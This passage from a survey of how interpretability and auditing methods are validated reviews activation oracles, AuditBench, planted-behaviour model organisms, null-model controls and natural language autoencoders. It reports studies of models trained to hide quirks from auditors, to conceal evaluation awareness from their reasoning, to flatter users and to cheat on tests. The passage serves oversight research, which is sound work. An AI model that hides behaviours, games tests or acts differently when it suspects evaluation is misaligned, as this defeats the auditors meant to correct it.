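The tests were quite unlike this training, because the answers were only in the target's weights, not in the text it was reading. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to recover those facts from activations on a sentence containing only the person's name. Accuracy was about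 14% for open models, up from 5% without the oracle training, and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle's answers helped an agent identify the field about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. But oracles often give wrong answers, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

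Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, offer a partial remedy. They ask the oracle each question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the questions.

Their benchmark, AObench, also addresses a problem they call *text inversion*. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. A correct answer is then no evidence that the oracle has extracted anything else from the target's internal state. The secret words avoid this problem because they never appear in the text.

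### When the scoring is at fault

Bauer and colleagues found that a test can also make an oracle look worse than it is. They asked the original type of oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. When the researchers instead scored each case by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83. This means that a randomly chosen sycophantic case had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one.

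An oracle can rank cases perfectly and still answer only half of them correctly. Suppose the score is the oracle's preference for "Yes" minus its preference for "No", and two sycophantic cases score −1 and −2 while two non-sycophantic cases score −4 and −5. With the cut-off at zero, the oracle answers "No" every time and is right half the time. But both sycophantic cases score above the other two, so a cut-off at −3 would get every case right.

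The 0.83 shows that the oracle picks up relevant information, but someone who asks it a single question still gets "No". An auditor needs cases with known answers to choose a better cut-off. Planted behaviours supply them, but the auditor would have to assume that the same cut-off works for a natural behaviour.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied whether a model internally registers that it is facing a test, a question Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to study without ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gives every prompt a label. They then tried ten linear classifiers, 22 scores from a method called the Jacobian lens, and activation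 oracles, but none of these recovered the label reliably. A bad cut-off can't explain the result, because they measured performance by AUC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

The label may be part of the problem. When the instructions stated outright that this was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers to one set of harmful requests but in only 0.4% of answers in a set of scenarios about misbehaving AI agents. The model presumably processed its instructions in both cases. In scenarios like the second set, a method that correctly detected the model's awareness of the evaluation would be marked wrong.

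### AuditBench: which tools help an investigator

A single planted behaviour can favour one tool by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations and half from documents. All of them were also trained not to confess, half more strongly than the others.

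The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them correctly identified the behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs on every model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
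| User-message sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a raw text outside the chat format. In user-message sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these techniques and runs them all at once. None of the three techniques needs access to the target's internals.

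Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easiest targets. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

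Some of the best results come from how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easier document-trained models, probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. User-message sampling exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training conversations had. If a behaviour emerged from ordinary training, there might be no such set of texts to recover.

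### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one version, a language model read the tool's output once and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided which outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate, a discrepancy the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

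They found three main reasons for it. Agents underused good tools and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead.

The remaining reason is that recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than inferring an unknown behaviour from the same evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder flagged "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which a judge who knows about the cheating will recognise as relevant. The agents didn't know about it and asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

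The size of the gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. A standalone score is still useful for improving a tool with few resources, but it can't replace a test with the kind of investigator that will use the tool.

Even when a tool helps an agent, the gain may come from something simpler than insight into the model's internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that a few good prompts might have revealed the behaviour anyway. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or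 without a tool's output, and had to predict others.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the *logit lens*, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into words, gave no reliable benefit. Internal tools are most interesting for models whose own explanations can't be trusted, and the gains there were small even though the rule was simple and the list of candidate facts was short.

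### Traces of narrow training

Some interpretability methods do very well on planted behaviours for a reason that may not carry over to natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models before and after researchers had planted something in them. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted topic, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

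δ_j = average of (activation after training − activation before training) at position j

This average difference alone often revealed the topic of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with baking instructions.

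An agent with this information identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, although it was allowed 50 exchanges instead of five.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its error by favouring text about cakes whatever it is reading. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the difference and left the rest unchanged. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as the researchers expected. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, which made the result hard to interpret.

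The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. A method that reads the traces may therefore succeed on almost every planted behaviour and still miss one that the model picked up during ordinary training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. When half the data was unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

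### The Model Organism Lottery

Separating the two effects requires models that show the same behaviour equally often but acquired it in different ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 such models from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: belief in eight false claims about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

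For each behaviour they used seven training methods. Six of them train a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, *integrated* training, repeats a stage of the model's original training with some of the data changed to favour the behaviour. This method is the closest to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident.

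The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the versions showed the behaviour at similar rates on relevant prompts. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On irrelevant prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. They also checked whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It sometimes could for the document-trained submarine models, so they left those models out of the main results.

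Without this matching, a difference between training methods would be hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor sends ten relevant prompts to a model that shows its behaviour with probability r each time. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, which is 65% for r = 0.1 and 97% for r = 0.3. If two training methods produced these two rates, the model with the higher rate would be easier to audit even if both models represented the behaviour in the same way. A stronger behaviour may also leave larger changes inside the model. AuditBench didn't match its models for behaviour strength, so its document-trained models may have been easier to audit partly because their behaviours were stronger.

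Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adapts the logit lens to changes in how successive layers represent information. Success varied widely between model versions that showed the same behaviour at the same rate. The oracles and steering usually had the least or second-least success on the integrated version. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods by difficulty varied between behaviours, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma.

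The researchers then used these models as teachers for *distillation*, in which they trained a clean model from the other family on a teacher's conversations. This produced 96 students, one of which they discarded as incoherent. As far as possible, they made each student show the behaviour as often as its teacher did. The table gives the average success of activation oracles.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Oracle success |
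|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

A possible reason is that researchers' training data often has an unnatural style, which affects the model in addition to the planted behaviour. A student is trained only on text in its teacher's ordinary style, with the behaviour embedded in it.

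Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain the differences. Reshuffling the training data for the cake models changed the scores much less than switching training methods did. The source of the data mattered more than its order. Submarine models trained on newly generated text were harder to read with steering and the logit lens than models trained on examples from existing datasets.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons with the oracles on OLMo, it clearly lowered success twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had seen a reliable drop, but they didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant, which may explain some of the disagreement. In two of their three models, though, the behaviour weakened only a little while the traces faded. They also read the activations with different methods.

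These are small models with harmless quirks, and two models with equal rates on one set of prompts may still differ in other ways. But whatever the exact numbers, the most important result for staged validation is that two models can do the same thing equally often and differ greatly in how easily a given method finds it. So even when testers know what they planted, they don't know whether the model represents it the way it would a naturally learned behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

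Natural behaviours could be harder to find than planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier in training a behaviour arises, the more it mixes with everything else the model learns. Their best results also came from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, and for many real behaviours no suitable earlier version exists.

### Can planted behaviours be made more realistic?

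One response is to measure and improve realism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose three conditions for a planted model. It should show the behaviour reliably, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce reasoning and activations that look like the original's on unrelated prompts.

Existing models often fail the last two. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Retraining them with preference pairs largely fixed this. The researchers also blend the trained weights with the original ones:

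final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

They tried this on a medical model with a planted bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients. As they lowered q from 1, its medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The bias stayed about as strong down to q = 0.8 and became too weak only at 0.6 and below.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, activations already looked natural without chat data, and adding it made the written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. One chat dataset introduced a new artefact, raising the share of reasoning written as bulleted lists from 1.5% to 11.1%.

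More realistic training doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, those that kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76). Narrow training can leave traces that expose a behaviour, but it can also damage a model so much that a method has less to read. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 medical models with biases about gender, age or race, and the pattern depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality (correlation −0.40).

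These correlations don't prove that realism causes the differences, and Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could optimise the measures without making the models more realistic. The measures also compare a planted model with the original, which doesn't have the behaviour. A close match shows that the planting changed little else, but with no natural example of the behaviour for comparison, it can't show that the behaviour has the form it would have taken in ordinary training.

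Some natural behaviours are well enough documented to provide such an example. Kane and colleagues used two to test a method that looks for hidden behaviours in a model by trying to teach them. They train the model on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster. To measure this, they divide the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength after training all the trainable weights.

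They began with five planted behaviours and matching controls, which ten different prompting attacks had failed to tell apart. Limited training separated all five pairs. It also worked on the seven *AuditBench* models that had passed their screening. They then turned to Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Other researchers had discovered this with a large search for revealing prompts, which found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the measure was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

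Nobody planted the false claims, so this success can't be an artefact of planting. But the method requires an auditor to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The natural test cases are behaviours that someone had already found, so they may be easier to find than the ones auditors most need to discover.

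## Negative controls and baselines

A method can find every planted behaviour and still be useless if it also reports behaviours in models that have none. Many of the tests so far, including SASC's on synthetic modules, can't detect this problem because every target has something to find. Researchers can check for it with *negative controls*, which are targets with nothing of the relevant kind to find. Kane and colleagues, for example, matched controls to their planted models.

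Testing a tool only on models with planted behaviours measures its hit rate but not its false-alarm rate. Suppose a tool correctly reports the planted behaviour in 90 of 100 models, but also reports a behaviour in 80 of 100 models that have none. An auditor then runs it on 1,000 models, of which 50 have a hidden behaviour. If both rates carry over, the tool flags 45 of the 50 and 760 of the other 950. Only 5.6% of its reports are right, compared with 5% if the auditor picked models at random. A second tool with the same hit rate but a 4% false-alarm rate would produce 45 right reports and 38 wrong ones, yet both tools would get the same score in a test on planted behaviours alone.

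### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported a well-known negative control in brain research in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They scanned a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

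Each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels also have correlated signals, so false positives can form clusters that look like an active brain region. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

Every major software package for brain scans already included such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues report in the journal version that 67 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one. Nobody could defend the salmon result as a discovery, which made the problem hard to ignore.

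### Heat maps of scrambled networks

A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon in tests of explanation methods, since it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from Gradient and Grad-CAM changed. But Guided Backpropagation, a version of Gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even with every layer scrambled, so its maps can't show what a network has learned.

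For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they scrambled the weights in several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird stayed visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the signs of the scores became random almost immediately. The method multiplies a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's difference from a blank image. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, so a viewer sees the digit and may mistake it for an explanation.

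A method can pass this test and still perform poorly, as Gradient does in SMERF, and failing the test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, the trained networks' maps highlighted that object and looked different from a random network's. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version. With a single object on a plain background, a faithful map may look much the same as an outline of the object, so the control needs pictures on which the two would differ.

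### Structure in random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on the language model BERT. It gives BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looks for directions in the activations that correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative. Without a correction for multiple tests, some correlations are significant. A *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, also does better than chance.

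The paper acknowledges that a correction would probably remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still turns each word into its own fixed list of numbers, and much of that information survives the later layers. A probe can therefore learn that activations produced by "awful" go with negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

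The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with explicit *null models*, versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. A researcher applies the same method to B null models and computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty null models are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained network, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

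The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** The null models kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe's predictions explain. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network clearly so.

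BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but these probe scores are not evidence that it has. The choice of null model determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Researchers can also scramble a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model.

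Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which words in a text activated each entry. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks for the largest model, but there was a gap for smaller models. In a further control, each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. This fits the explanation for the probes, because the control destroys the words' identity.

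The high scores on random networks may not be false alarms. If an entry in a random network responds only to the word "the", a description that says so is correct. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may faithfully represent a very simple computation. Even so, a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts.

A different measure, the entropy of each entry's activity across words, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is 0 bits for an entry that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the entries there represent more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in later layers.

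*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One baseline fixes the dictionary's directions at random values, another fixes the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry, and a third limits how far the directions can move from a random start. On real activations, the baselines scored 0.87 on description quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

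The third baseline still leaves a lot of room for learning, because its directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction within that limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. The two fully frozen baselines are therefore the stricter test of the scores.

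### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the random seed, or on an uncorrected number of tests, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This happens, for instance, when a researcher looks for a single direction but the concept takes up several.
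- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read a property from the activations, then claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics address the estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch. For misspecification, the paper recommends that researchers report how poorly their best explanation fits. Null models do little about non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems, because two incompatible explanations of a trained network could both outperform every random baseline.

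The paper argues that many of the fixes for these flaws so far, such as random baselines and probes with limited capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. This is its response to the objection that the flaws belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

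### Floors and ceilings for probes

A probe can beat every random network and still show little about what the model has worked out, because the answer may be obvious from the text. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed reading each probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, without the model. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's result becomes

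share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg first tested this on small transformers trained on a statistical task with a known exact floor and ceiling. When the data changed, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it. The new data contained less information about the answer, and the model still extracted about the same share of it, so the lower score did not show that the model's representation had got worse.

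Garg then turned to published claims about language models, including Marks and Tegmark's 2023 claim that such models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. The baseline for this claim was a classifier whose only inputs were short sequences of words and letters. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. It could presumably do this by learning which number words tend to come before and after "larger than". A probe's high accuracy on those statements is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

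The evidence from transfer is much stronger. When Garg trained the wording classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.49, no better than chance. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, so they were not relying on the wording of the number statements.

| Published claim | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
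| Truth, from number statements to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Locations of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Locations of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board, as black or white discs | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, as own or opponent's discs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The rows for locations give R² for the larger of two models, and the others give accuracy. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs. The floor is based on who placed each disc and ignores these flips. The simple probe for black and white discs scored below this floor, but the probe in the last row recovered most of the information that flips add, so the model seems to track the board relative to whose turn it is.

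The shares for the language models are only approximate. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, so the shares are too low if the true ceiling is lower. They are too high if a better predictor would raise the floor. A high share shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Checking the scores for neuron descriptions

Scores for verbal descriptions can also leave out false alarms. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Among pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it activates only on the first three. "Animal" fits all six, including the three that don't activate the neuron. If raters see only strongly activating pictures, which may be the most common form of evaluation, "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet".

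The reverse check is whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron. It gives "dog" a perfect score even though that description leaves out the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids both errors by dividing the number of pictures that fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They start with the correct labels for a neuron's concept, then either remove half of them at random or add random false labels until the total doubles. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell noticeably.

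| Score | Half the labels missing | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation between fitting and other inputs | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
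| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of 18 scores passed both tests, which required more than 90% on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones. These were correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

SASC and MAIA used scores close to the difference in average activation, which often failed to detect missing labels, as in the earlier example of "football" and "sport". Correlation is otherwise one of the best scores, but it becomes much worse at detecting descriptions that are too broad when only top-activating and random inputs are used, as in the scoring of the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions.

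Most failures occur because neurons activate rarely. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Its accuracy is 99.9%, because it is correct on the 9,980 inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron. IoU excludes those inputs, so the description scores 0.5, compared with 1 for a description that fits only the 10 activating inputs.

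The researchers also compared the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all inputs did best, at 0.88, but correlation on top-activating and random inputs reached only 0.66. Cosine similarity came second at 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a flaw that had not shown up in either label test.

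## Natural tasks without ground truth

An ordinary model has no planted behaviour or hand-set weights to compare an explanation with. Testers can still collect five kinds of evidence about the explanation, but each kind can also support a wrong explanation.

| Evidence | What a success supports | How a wrong explanation can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts behaviour on new inputs | The explanation captures a real pattern | A different explanation may make the same predictions on the inputs tried |
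| Changing the part it names changes the output as expected | That part influences the output | The change may work for another reason, such as pushing the model towards a particular word |
| An independent method agrees | The result is not a quirk of one method | Both methods may share data or assumptions |
| Human experts agree | The explanation fits what the field believes | The experts may be wrong, or the method may have learned their answer |
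| It helps someone do a task | The explanation contains useful information | A false explanation can contain a useful hint |

MAIA's test on real neurons is an example of the first kind, and AuditBench's comparison of tools measures the last. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic presented in May 2026, show how these kinds of evidence can be combined, because the researchers used every kind except agreement with experts.

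### How a natural language autoencoder works

Of an NLA's two copies of the target model, the *verbaliser* writes the description and the *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from it. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation itself in place of one word, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor lacks the layers after the one that the activation came from, and sees only the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

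L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to a smaller error.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

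Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

Two fresh copies of a model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on examples in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a piece of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking where the text broke off. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions thus get their style, and perhaps some of their content, from another model's guesses, which the researchers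 acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that passing this test does not make the text a true description of the activation. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "a text about dogs" for every recipe and "a recipe" for every text about dogs. The reconstructor would learn the swap and recover the activations just as well, so the training signal would not correct the false descriptions.

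*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in the starting examples false. That NLA reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although another Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims about the text to be false. Even the normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

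One likely reason is that a few true words carry most of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to state only falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could decode.

The training does remove some errors. When the researchers ended every starting example with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space and gave no information about the particular activation. A false claim that differs from one activation to the next can still help the reconstructor, so training puts less pressure on the verbaliser to drop it.

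These figures come from a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, as were 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Its reconstructions were worse, though, with an FVE of only 0.61.

Some researchers have responded by changing what they score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately instead of treating a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues point out that the usual reward can be the same for descriptions that imply different things about an activation. Suppose an activation were a single number. One description might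 imply that it is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another that it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an expected squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same reward although they rule out different values. Lek and colleagues train the verbaliser on the whole distribution of compatible activations, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models.

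### Anthropic's quantitative checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested their NLAs on five tasks where they could tell what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one task. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. They use the tasks to compare NLAs and don't claim the scores show a special ability to read activations.

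Another test checked whether the two copies had developed a secret code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but the test would not reveal the swap of dogs and recipes, because that would survive translation.

Two further checks offer some help in spotting false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details. But they established both patterns on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning,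 which matter most in an audit.

### Measuring whether Claude suspects a test

The first section described a measure of Claude's awareness of being tested, and the objection that the measure might only track artificial wording. The results are useful for judging that objection. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in Claude's responses and counted the transcript as aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

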